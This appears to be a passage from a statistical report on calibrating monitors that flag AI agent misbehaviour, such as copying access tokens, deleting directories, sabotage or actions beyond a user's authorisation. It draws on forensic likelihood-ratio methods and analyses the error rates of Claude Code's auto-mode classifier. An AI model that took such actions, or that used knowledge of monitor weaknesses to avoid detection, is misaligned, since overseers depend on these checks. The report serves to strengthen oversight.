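| Method | Median error in log₁₀ of the ratio | The same error as a factor |
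|---|---|---|
| Pool adjacent violators | 0.072 | 1.18 |
| Kernel densities | 0.088 | 1.22 |
| Logistic calibration | 0.124 | 1.33 |
| Normal densities, shared spread | 0.281 | 1.9 |
| Normal densities, separate spreads | 0.552 | 3.6 |

Logistic calibration tended to give likelihood ratios too close to 1. It still did much better than fitting normal densities with a shared spread, because the different-source scores were heavily skewed. Both methods make the log likelihood ratio a linear function of the score.

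The ranking may not carry over to monitors. In the populations that the study specified, the true ratios of the test pairs range only from about 0.3 to 3.7, so we can't infer from the errors how accurate the methods are for ratios in the thousands. Few developers have 3,000 positives, too. The study also describes a simulation by Ali with 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, where logistic calibration was the most accurate of the three main methods even for oddly shaped distributions, but Ali preferred pool adjacent violators, whose results varied less between samples. Ali's simulation is closer to the situation of a developer with a few dozen confirmed cases, and its accuracy results support using logistic calibration, which fits a two-parameter line.

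### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually measure calibration on probabilities. They sort N cases into bins by stated probability and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, p_b is their average stated probability and y_b is the fraction that are really positive. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose 80 actions have an average stated probability of 10%, and 12 of them (15%) are misbehaviour. Another 20 have an average of 80%, and 13 of them (65%) are misbehaviour. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

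To apply this measure to likelihood ratios, a developer must choose a base rate and use it to convert each ratio to a probability, so the result depends on the base rate as well as on the bins. The measure also doesn't reflect how well the monitor separates the classes, so a monitor that assigns the base rate to every action has zero error even though it is useless. At very low base rates, almost any monitor that outputs small probabilities has a low error.

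### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Forensic scientists more often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which works on the ratios themselves. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the definition, which in the notation of monitors is

Cllr = ½ [ (1/N_M) Σ log₂(1 + 1/rᵢ) + (1/N_B) Σ log₂(1 + rⱼ) ].

The first sum runs over the N_M positives and the second over the N_B negatives. The formula gives the log loss in bits, assuming even prior odds. A positive with ratio r then has a posterior probability of r / (1 + r), and the negative logarithm of that is log₂(1 + 1/r). Perfect ratios, infinite for every positive and zero for every negative, give a loss of 0. A monitor that always returns a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a loss of exactly 1, so a loss above 1 means that the ratios are worse than no information.

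Cllr rises with both poor discrimination and poor calibration, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm can separate the two. The developer runs the algorithm on the test cases, using their true labels, and recomputes Cllr with the resulting ratios. These ratios are as well calibrated as the ranking allows, so the new value, Cllr-min, measures discrimination. The difference, Cllr-cal = Cllr − Cllr-min, measures calibration.

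Take eight invented cases, four of each kind, in which one benign action has a ratio of 500.

| True class | Stated ratio | Penalty in bits | Ratio after pooling | Penalty after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 200 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Misbehaviour | 30 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Misbehaviour | 5 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Misbehaviour | 0.5 | 1.58 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Benign | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
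| Benign | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | 500 | 8.97 | 4 | 2.32 |

The penalties average 0.48 for misbehaviour and 2.41 for benign conduct, so Cllr is 1.44. Although six of the eight ratios favour the correct hypothesis, a reviewer starting from even odds would do better to ignore all eight. After pooling, Cllr falls to 0.45, so the other 0.99 is calibration loss. If the misleading ratio of 500 had been 2, Cllr before pooling would have been 0.52.

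Cllr-min is optimistic on so few cases, because the pooling is fitted to the labels of the same cases it is scored on. The pooling gives three benign actions a ratio of zero, which three examples are too few to justify. Van Lierop and colleagues add that a large Cllr-cal doesn't show whether the ratios are too high or too low, or for which class. They also question whether misleading evidence should get the same penalty in both directions.

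There is also no agreed value for a good Cllr. van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood-ratio systems, 80 of which reported Cllr. Values ran from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. Of the speaker recognition publications, 93% reported Cllr, while none of those on DNA analysis did. The reviewers attribute much of the spread in values to differences between datasets and recommend shared public benchmarks. A developer can use Cllr to compare monitors on the same test set, but not to compare a value with one from another laboratory.

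### Performance at one base rate

Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, show that Cllr is proportional to the error rate summed over every possible decision threshold. This makes it a fair summary for someone who doesn't know the base rate, but a good total can hide a bad region. They therefore also test each threshold separately. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, someone who trusts the ratios flags an action when its posterior odds exceed 1. The resulting error rate is

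π × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

When misbehaviour is the rarer class, never flagging anything has an error rate of π, the base rate of misbehaviour. If using the ratios gives a higher error rate, they are badly calibrated at that base rate, and the developer would make better decisions without them.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold for flagging an action is a likelihood ratio of 9,999. Suppose half of misbehaviour and 1 in 5,000 benign actions have ratios above it. Missed misbehaviour then contributes 0.00005 to the error rate and false alarms contribute 0.0002. The total is 0.00025, two and a half times the error rate of never flagging. If those benign actions have ratios of about 10,000, they add only 0.0013 to Cllr.

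Speaker recognition researchers ran into this problem in 2010, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology changed the costs and prior in its regular evaluation, which was equivalent to lowering the base rate from about 9% to 0.1%. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not know at first how to calibrate their systems, and that the organisers underestimated how many test cases they needed. Their rule of thumb is to have at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold of interest in both the calibration data and the test data. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate of 10%, each set would need about 300,000 benign actions and 300 cases of misbehaviour. Developers can collect that many benign actions from ordinary traffic, but they can rarely collect 300 cases of misbehaviour.

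### Checks that a calibrated ratio must pass

Some calibration checks need no positives. A calibrated ratio satisfies P(r | M) = r × P(r | B). Summing both sides over every value of r gives 1 on the left, because probabilities sum to 1, and the average ratio over benign conduct on the right, so that average must be 1. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive this and the corresponding result for positives, that 1/r must average 1 over them. In the invented example, the four benign ratios average 125, which clearly fails the check, though four cases are too few for a serious test.

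A low average is harder to interpret. In the example with two normal distributions, the rare benign scores above 3 contribute half of the average. A sample of 500 benign actions has an even chance of containing no score above 3, and its average ratio will then tend to be about 0.5 even if every ratio is correct.

The same fact limits how many benign actions can have large ratios. If more than a fraction 1/k of them had ratios above k, those actions alone would push the average above 1. Vergeer (2023), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, uses this limit to judge how many scores a system needs. If a monitor scores 100,000 benign actions, no more than about 100 should have ratios above 1,000. If 400 do, the monitor's large ratios are too high.

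A developer who runs these checks on unlabelled traffic has to allow for the misbehaviour in it. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 100,000 actions contains about ten bad ones. If each has a ratio of 10,000, they raise the average ratio from 1 to 2 but add only ten to the number of actions with ratios above 1,000. Counting is therefore the safer check on unlabelled data.

A monitor that always returns 1 passes both checks, so passing them proves little. The reweighting test that Cranmer and colleagues ran on their five-dimensional data is more demanding, and also uses examples of misbehaviour. Since P(x | M) = r(x) × P(x | B), weighting each benign action by r(x) should give the benign actions the same distribution as the misbehaviour. A second classifier is then trained to tell the two apart. If it can't, the ratios may be right or the classifier may be too weak, so Cranmer and colleagues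 also train it on the unweighted cases, which it should separate easily. The test exposed bad ratios both from a poorly trained classifier and from a well-trained one with poor calibration. When training and calibration were both good, the result was almost the same as with the exact ratios.

The second classifier can detect more errors in the ratio if it is given transcripts rather than only scores. In the earlier example, a monitor gave the same score to copying an access token and deleting a directory, and their shared ratio was about 20. Weighting benign cases with that score by 20 makes the score as common in the weighted benign data as in the misbehaviour data, so a classifier given only scores would detect no error. A classifier given the transcripts would find that token copying makes up 0.2% of the weighted benign cases and 10% of the misbehaviour. Calibrating the score guarantees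 only that the two groups have matching scores.

The check needs more benign actions when the monitor is strong, because a few of them have most of the total weight. With the two normal distributions, a million weighted benign actions are equivalent to only about 123 unweighted ones.

### Glass fragments and disputed texts

Two forensic studies from 2026 show what calibration adds. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) uses measurements of 18 elements in fragments from 1,053 glass panels to assess whether two fragments came from the same panel. The standard statistical model describes how measurements vary within and between panels, and computes the ratio directly from the two densities. But glass data don't follow the normal distributions the model assumes, and its raw ratios are poor. An earlier project had reduced the cost on similar German data from about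 1 to 0.15 by transforming the measurements, but calibration error still made up 70% of the remaining cost.

Vergeer instead trained the model's parameters as a neural network, with Cllr as the loss. Over 21 random splits of the data, the best version had an average test Cllr of 0.034. The older approach, which fits the standard model and then calibrates its output, did better, with 0.022. Vergeer regards the remaining gap as worth closing, because a ratio recalibrated afterwards can no longer be read directly as how similar the fragments are, divided by how typical such glass is. A monitor's raw score rarely has such an interpretation in the first place, so for monitors the result supports calibrating afterwards.

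The other study, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026), illustrates the risk of small calibration sets. It examines LambdaG, a method that tests whether two texts have the same author. LambdaG's score already has the form of a log likelihood ratio, but it adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, so long and repetitive texts get absurd values, in one case above 3,300. The raw scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve text collections in the method's original tests. After logistic calibration, Cllr ranged from 0.219 for chat logs to 0.888 for academic papers.

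On two further collections, of emails and tweets, calibration sometimes produced costs above 1. Barlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of the calibration sets, which had 40 and 60 text pairs, half of them positives. So 20 or 30 positives can be too few even to fit a line with two parameters. Their alternative, which needs no labelled pairs, multiplies the raw score by the share of words in the disputed text that occur only once. This reduces the score for repetitive texts. Averaged over fifteen collections, it did at least as well as logistic calibration in 45% of tests, and it was more reliable on short texts. They have no mathematical explanation of why it works so well, and it depends on the particular way LambdaG inflates scores. A developer who knows why a monitor's scores are inflated might find a similar fixed correction, but would still need positives to test it.

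### The dispute over score-based ratios

Some forensic scientists object to turning scores into ratios at all. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* argues that a score contains less information than the measurements behind it, and that the right benchmark is the ratio based on the full measurements. The most information is lost when a score measures similarity but not rarity. Two fragments of a common glass and two fragments of a rare one may match equally well, but only the rare match is strong evidence. In the simulation, kernel densities had a median error of 0.204 when applied to similarity-only scores, against 0.088 for scores that also reflected rarity. Choosing the worse score therefore added more error than choosing logistic calibration over kernel densities. A monitor has the same weakness if it rates how alarming an action looks without accounting for how often benign users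 do it.

In the paper on classes of likelihood-ratio systems, Vergeer accepts that scores lose information but doesn't think this rules out using them. Vergeer argues that there is no single true ratio, because the value depends on what one takes as the evidence. In practice, one must choose between using the available ratio and relying on the prior odds alone, and Vergeer proves that using a well-calibrated ratio can't do worse on average.

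The proof uses strictly proper scoring rules, such as log loss, under which a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. Among cases that share a monitor score, the posterior from a calibrated ratio is the true frequency of misbehaviour, so no other forecast for that group, including the prior, can have a better expected result. Averaging over all scores gives the theorem. The same argument shows that a calibrated ratio from the full measurements does at least as well as one from the score.

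The monitor that gives token copying and directory deletion the same score illustrates both positions. At a base rate of 1%, their shared ratio of about 20 raises the probability of misbehaviour to 17%. The correct probabilities are 91% for token copying and 9% for deletion, so the ratio is wrong for every individual action with that score. But 17% of all actions with that score are misbehaviour, and a reviewer who knows this is better informed than one who knows only the base rate.

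Vergeer's theorem justifies using a score to choose which of many actions to review. It is less help to someone whose legitimate work always resembles an attack, such as a security researcher, because their ratios will be too high every time. Vergeer concedes that systems can be biased against particular suspects in this way, but replies that ratios from full measurements have similar biases that are harder to see. The theorem also assumes good calibration, and Vergeer warns that a badly calibrated system can do worse than the prior alone, even if it uses all the measurements.

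## What class imbalance does to training and to calibration measures

Developers have to train and calibrate monitors with very few positive examples and very many negative ones. This class imbalance makes a fitted classifier less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. It also lets monitors that detect nothing score well on common measures of calibration.

### Why the number of positives limits precision

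The best-studied case is logistic regression, which models the log odds of misbehaviour as a linear function, α + βx, where x is one score or a list of features. Logistic calibration and linear probes trained with log loss both have this form.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied outcomes such as wars, using data on pairs of countries in which only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were at war. In the formula for the precision of the fit, an observation with predicted probability p has weight p(1 − p). Most peaceful pairs have a p close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the precision. The total weight can't exceed the number of positives, because p(1 − p) is less than p and the fitted probabilities in a logistic regression add up to the number of positives.

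Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that as a dataset grows and its share of positives shrinks towards zero, the standard errors of α and β fall with the square root of the number of positives. The size of the whole dataset drops out. Wang's simulations show the effect on β:

| Examples | Average number of positives | Mean squared error of β |
|---|---|---|
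| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.0067 |

A thousand times as much data reduced the error only ninefold, roughly in line with the eightfold increase in positives. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) gives a rule of thumb consistent with this, using examples in which events always make up 2% of cases: 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty.

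### The limit of unlimited negatives

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the positives stay fixed and the number of negatives, N, grows without limit. The intercept α falls like −log N, as it must when positives become an ever smaller share of the data. The slope β usually settles at the value that satisfies

x̄_M = E_B[x e^{βx}] / E_B[e^{βx}],

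where x̄_M is the average of x over the positives and E_B is an average over benign conduct. In words, the fit weights each benign action by e^{βx} and chooses β so that the weighted benign average equals the average of the positives. This is the reweighting test that Cranmer and colleagues used, except that only the averages have to match. If benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean m_B and variance v, then β = (x̄_M − m_B) / v.

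So the slope depends on the positives only through their average. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, by replacing the active ones with a single point at their average. The intercept changed greatly, but the six slopes changed little compared with their sampling error.

More benign data therefore can't make up for an unlucky sample of misbehaviour. The earlier monitor's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 on benign actions and 3 on misbehaviour, and a score of 5 has a true ratio of about 36,000. With ten positives, the standard error of their average score is 0.32. The estimated ratio is about 18,000 if that average is one standard error too low and about 65,000 if it is one standard error too high.

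The fit also doesn't depend on how the positives spread around their average. If sabotage tends to happen in very short or very long sessions, the average length of those sessions may match that of benign ones, and β for session length would be zero. To capture this pattern, the developer would have to add a feature such as the distance from a typical length.

Owen's limit can also fail. If extreme values of x are too common among benign actions, any positive slope gives those actions enormous weights, so the slope shrinks towards zero. In a test with one positive at x = 1 and very heavy-tailed negatives, the slope β fell from 0.12 with ten negatives to 0.00001 with 100,000. Capping the feature prevents this. If the positives' average lies beyond every benign value, as it can with a very good monitor, no weighting of benign actions can reach it and the slope grows without bound.

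These results assume few features relative to positives, while a probe may read thousands of activations. Suppose a probe reads 1,000 independent activations, each with variance 1 in both classes, and the class averages are 3 standard deviations apart. With ten positives and unlimited negatives, Owen's formula gives a direction that is mostly noise in the positives' average. New misbehaviour would score only about 0.9 standard deviations above benign conduct, while the ten training positives would score about 10 above it. Calibrating on those ten would give likelihood ratios that are far too large. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 features, where predicted probabilities became more inflated as positives became rarer. Tyagi and Heimersheim judge probes reliable with a handful of positives,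 so learning from real activations is presumably easier than in my worst-case example, perhaps because the classes differ more.

King and Zeng also show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. In a simple case with a known slope, the bias in the intercept is about −1 / (2N_M), where N_M is the number of positives. With ten positives, the estimated odds would be about 5% too low, which is small next to a random error of about 37%. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, a set of course notes, reports that King and Zeng's correction overcorrects somewhat with fewer than about 200 observations. The notes recommend penalised likelihood instead, which also gives a finite estimate when the positives and negatives don't overlap.

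### Undersampling, class weights and the intercept

Since most negatives add so little, developers often discard many of them before training, which is called undersampling. Suppose a developer keeps every positive and a random share c of the negatives. The odds of misbehaviour at every x are then 1/c times the real odds, and the fitted log odds become

α + βx + log(1/c).

The slope stays the same and only the intercept shifts. Giving each positive 1/c times the weight of a negative causes the same shift.

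The developer can undo it by adding log c to the fitted intercept. King and Zeng write the same correction in terms of base rates. If π is the base rate in deployment and q is the share of positives in the training data, they subtract

log [ (1 − π)/π × q/(1 − q) ],

which equals log(1/c). Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the version for probabilities. If the classifier outputs γ, the corrected probability is

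p = cγ / (1 − γ + cγ).

Without the correction, every probability is too high, because log(1/c) is positive. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer who balances the classes keeps about 1 in 10,000 negatives, with these effects:

| Real probability | Likelihood ratio | Output after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 101 | 99.0% |
| 50% | 9,999 | 99.99% |

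If a classifier trained on balanced classes learned nothing, it would give every action a 50% probability of being misbehaviour, which implies 500,000 cases per million actions instead of 100. This inflation doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the likelihood ratio, because a balanced classifier's odds already equal that ratio.

The correction works only if the developer discards benign actions at random, as King and Zeng stress. If the developer instead keeps the ones that look most like misbehaviour, P(x | B) itself changes, and no constant can correct for that change.

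Phelps and colleagues also examined the common shortcut of undersampling and then applying Platt scaling to the classifier's probabilities. They prove that even if the classifier fits the undersampled data perfectly, this can't recover the right probabilities unless the developer first converts those probabilities to log odds. For imperfect classifiers, they recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log odds, although fitting a curve requires more positive examples than fitting a line.

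How many negatives to keep depends on how hard they are to collect. King and Zeng advise collecting no more than about two to five per positive when each takes effort to measure. According to Wang's formulas, keeping k negatives per positive multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/k if the features carry little information, and by more if they are informative. In a simulation with about 400 positives, keeping one negative per positive lost a lot of precision, while keeping about 25 did almost as well as using the full dataset. Developers can collect benign agent actions easily, so the main reason to discard any is to save computation.

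Copying positives adds no information, and Wang shows that it can reduce precision when the number of copies is random. Doubling the positives on average in this way raises the variance by 25%.

A developer can also weight the remaining negatives by 1/c, which removes the shift during training. Wang proves that fitting without weights and correcting the intercept afterwards is at least as precise. King and Zeng usually prefer weighting, because it works better when the true relationship isn't a straight line. The difference in precision disappears when the developer keeps many more negatives than positives.

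### A test on clinical predictions

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured what happens when researchers balance the classes and don't correct the result. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. For each scenario they ran 2,000 simulations and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. They compared no correction with undersampling, oversampling by copying positives, and SMOTE, which invents new positives by interpolating between existing ones.

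Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log odds to make its probabilities right on average. If 1% of cases are events and the classes are balanced for training, the formula above gives an intercept of −log 99, or about −4.6.

| Share of events | Predicted intercept after balancing | Median found after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
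| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting only the model intercept on the original data brought the balanced models' medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left 50 cases for 24 predictors. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying, also made the probabilities too extreme, which refitting the intercept can't fix.

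Balancing didn't help the models separate the classes either. It never raised the median area under the ROC curve, and undersampling often lowered it. The same pattern appeared in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Balancing increased the share of cancers detected at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowering the threshold on the uncorrected model did the same.

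The study covers only logistic regression, and its rarest events are about a hundred times more common than misbehaviour at 1 in 10,000. Its literature review is inconclusive about other models. However, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* describes later work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling improved apparent discrimination for some machine learning algorithms but often made them predict too many events. A developer who balances the classes should therefore correct for the balancing, whatever model they use.

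### Why calibration error looks good at low base rates

Consider a monitor that outputs zero for every action. All actions fall into one bin, where the average stated probability is 0 and the fraction of misbehaviour is π. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed frequency, is

|0 − π| = π.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the error is 0.0001, which looks nearly perfect for a monitor that misses everything.

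A useful monitor can have a higher calibration error than one that always outputs zero. The hypothetical monitor from the start of the report flags 10,089 of a million actions, of which 90, or 0.89%, are real cases. If it gives flagged actions a probability of 2% and all others the correct 0.001%, its calibration error is about 0.00011.

Binning makes this worse. *JUCAL* (2026) computes the error with 15 equal-width bins, so the lowest bin covers probabilities up to 6.7%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that bin would contain every action with a likelihood ratio below about 700, and overestimates for some actions could cancel underestimates for others. The higher bins contain the actions that a reviewer would open, but they have few cases and almost no weight in the average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that estimates from such sparse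 bins have very high variance.

*JUCAL* contrasts calibration error with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A proper rule does give a more informative monitor a better score, but the improvement is tiny at low base rates, because a monitor that always outputs the base rate π already has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is close to zero.

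*MIRROR* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays. Across 12,000 test images, it had a calibration error of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.045, both of which seem good. However, always predicting each finding's base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.047. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier never flagged 11 of the 14 findings.

The classifier had still learned something about every finding. Its average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct averaged over all thresholds, was 1.6 to 6.8 times what random ranking would give. *MIRROR* recommends choosing a separate threshold for each finding and reporting every score beside that of a monitor with no skill. Developers of misbehaviour monitors could easily do the same.

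### Measures for each class

An obvious remedy is to calculate calibration error separately for each class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) does this for three clinical models and finds much larger errors for positives than for negatives, however many bins it uses.

Splitting calibration error by true class can mislead, though. If the hypothetical monitor is perfectly calibrated, it gives flagged actions a probability of 0.89%. Its outputs for real misbehaviour average about 0.8%, while the outcome is always 1, so the error for positives is about 99% even though every probability is correct. Training on balanced classes without correcting the outputs would cut that error to about 10% by inflating them. van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study for a similar mistake, which was to treat a lower Brier score among positives as evidence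 that undersampling had improved the probabilities.

The true positive rate, the calibration intercept, the calibration slope and Cllr avoid this problem. The slope should be 1, and it shows whether probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough. Cllr gives an infinite penalty to a monitor that always outputs a likelihood ratio of zero. If the developer has undersampled the test set, they must calculate the intercept and slope with that set's own odds.

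All four depend on the number of positives. For the monitor with normally distributed scores and unlimited benign data, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Measure | With 10 positives | With 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate near 90% | ±19 points | ±6 points |
| Calibration intercept, as a factor in the odds | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.21 | ±0.07 |
| Cllr, true value 0.24 | ±0.22 | ±0.07 |

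Ten positives are enough to detect an uncorrected balancing shift, which multiplies the odds by 10,000, but too few to detect odds that are 50% too high. Measuring Cllr to within 0.05 takes about 200 positives. Estimates from real data are similarly uncertain. One finding in *MIRROR* had only 24 positives among the 12,000 images, and the 95% interval for its area under the ROC curve ran from 0.615 to 0.820.

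### Density-ratio rescoring

In *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (September 2026), Kim and Park proposed leaving the training data unbalanced and adding a second score based on a density ratio. They obtain it by raking, a survey method that reweights one group until its averages match those of another. They weight each negative in proportion to e^{θφ(x)}, where φ(x) is a list of features, and choose θ so that the negatives' weighted feature averages nearly match the positives' averages. If the log of the true likelihood ratio is a linear function of the features and the match is exact, θφ(x) equals that log ratio plus a constant. Kim and Park note that with the original features alone, this is Owen's limit.

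Their method puts θφ(x) and the ordinary classifier's score on a common scale, then adds half of the scaled θφ(x) to the scaled score. They tested it on 24 tabular datasets with 10 to 130 negatives per positive, using five types of classifier and 30 random splits. With 128 extra nonlinear features, mean average precision rose from 0.422 to 0.455, and average precision improved on every dataset.

The gain over better alternatives is less clear. Weighting the classes during training gave 0.440, gradient boosting 0.427 and a balanced random forest 0.424, and none of these differed significantly from the new method. Kim and Park also fitted plain logistic regression to the same features, and with weak regularisation it reached 0.459 on its own. They therefore concede that their results don't show that raking is necessary. Much of the improvement may come from the extra features.

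The datasets are also far more balanced than agent traffic. On the most imbalanced one, with 32 positives among 4,177 cases, rescoring had an average precision of 0.026 and class weighting had 0.028.

The combined score mixes two rescaled quantities and isn't a likelihood ratio, despite the method's name. Kim and Park convert it to a probability with Platt scaling on held-out data. They evaluate ranking and Brier scores, but not whether the ratios are calibrated. Their smallest dataset has 13 positives, about two of them in the held-out data. Across all datasets, between 1.3% and 1.4% of the fitted Platt maps had a zero or negative slope, so for those maps higher scores didn't mean higher probabilities.

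## How large a ratio finite data can support

For rare misbehaviour, the scores that matter are often higher than any in the calibration data. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an action needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to reach even odds of being misbehaviour, and very few benign actions can have a ratio that high.

In the model where benign scores are normally distributed around 0 and misbehaviour scores around 3, a score of 4 has a ratio of about 1,800. Only about 3 in 100,000 benign actions score above 4, so a sample of 10,000 benign actions contains 0.3 of them on average, and 73% of such samples contain none. A developer who states a ratio of 1,800 has therefore extrapolated it from a normal curve fitted to much lower scores. The ratio reaches 9,999 at a score of 4.57, and only about one benign action in 410,000 scores higher than that.

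Whatever the shape of the curve, at most 1 in k benign actions can have a calibrated ratio above k, so 10,000 benign examples from any monitor contain on average at most one with a ratio above 10,000. Morrison and Poh (2018) make the same point about forensic scores in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*. Large ratios come from the tails of the distributions, where adding or removing a few examples greatly changes the estimated density.

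In *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) fitted kernel densities to the scores of a detector of faked face images, using 6,367 frames from 199 real videos and a larger number of fakes. Real images mostly scored near 0.4 and fakes near 0.6, with few scores in between. Some images got likelihood ratios between a thousand and ten billion, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the smooth curves continuing into regions with almost no data.

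### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor flags none of n benign actions. The observed false positive rate is zero and the estimated ratio of a flag is infinite, but the data only rule out false positive rates above some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

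By the rule of three, a monitor that raises no false flags on 10,000 benign actions could still have a true false-flag rate of 3 in 10,000. If it catches 80% of misbehaviour, the data support a likelihood ratio of at least 0.8 / 0.0003, or about 2,700.

The same formula gives the sample that a claim needs. A ratio of 10,000 with a true positive rate of 80% requires a false positive rate of at most 0.8 / 10,000, or 8 in 100,000. Setting 3 / n equal to that gives n = 37,500. Each false flag that turns up raises the requirement:

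| Ratio claimed, at an 80% true positive rate | Benign cases needed with no false flag | With one false flag | With five false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 375 | 590 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 3,750 | 5,900 | 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 37,500 | 59,000 | 131,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.75 million | 5.9 million | 13 million |

Even a monitor whose true ratio meets the claim will often fail this test. If the true ratio is 20,000, the chance of seeing no false flags in 37,500 benign actions is only 22%. A developer should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum.

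The calculation treats the true positive rate as known, but uncertainty about that rate has a fairly small effect on the likelihood ratio. If a monitor flags eight of ten positives, the 95% lower limit on its true positive rate is 49%, and using this limit instead of the observed 80% lowers the ratio by less than a factor of two. The estimated false positive rate, however, can be wrong by any factor. A few positives and very many negatives can therefore be enough to estimate the ratio for a flag. The ratio for an exact high score is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many positives score near that value.

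Independence is a more serious assumption. If 10,000 benign actions come from 200 sessions, and the monitor tends to flag either several actions in a session or none, the effective sample size could be close to 200. The upper limit on the false positive rate would then be 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

Forensic scientists have simpler rules for the largest ratio to report. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* suggests a maximum of roughly the number of independent examples under the alternative hypothesis, which for monitors means benign cases. Its data support ratios in the hundreds, and it recommends reporting only the order of magnitude.

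*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) derives a similar limit for two samples that share some feature. If n_k of the L people in a database have the feature, the naive ratio is L / n_k, which is infinite when nobody has it, even if the database holds only one person. The Bayesian ratio is (L + 1) / (n_k + 1), so it can't exceed L + 1. The equivalent for a monitor is adding one false flag to the count. With 10,000 benign actions and no flags, this gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a third of the rule-of-three limit. The Bayesian figure is a single estimate to use in Bayes' rule, while the rule of three gives a rate that the true one is unlikely to exceed.

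### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The negatives were 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, of which the classifier blocked 0.4%. The positives were 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17% of them. These rates correspond to about 40 false flags and 9 misses, so the ratio of a flag is

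(43 / 52) / (40 / 10,000) ≈ 207.

The usual interval works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/43 − 1/52 + 1/40 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.17.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 148 to 289. About 86% of the variance comes from the 40 false flags and the rest from the 52 positives, so collecting more benign traffic would narrow the interval with far less effort than collecting more examples of misbehaviour.

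An action that the classifier allows has a ratio of (9 / 52) / (9,960 / 10,000), or about 0.17, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.31. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the nine misses, so more benign traffic would barely narrow the interval.

Anthropic doesn't give a base rate, so the table tries several:

| Assumed base rate | Probability that a blocked action is misbehaviour | 95% interval from the ratio | Misbehaviour among allowed actions |
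|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 60% to 74% | 1 in 570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 13% to 22% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.8% | 1 in 57,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.015% to 0.029% | 1 in 5.8 million |

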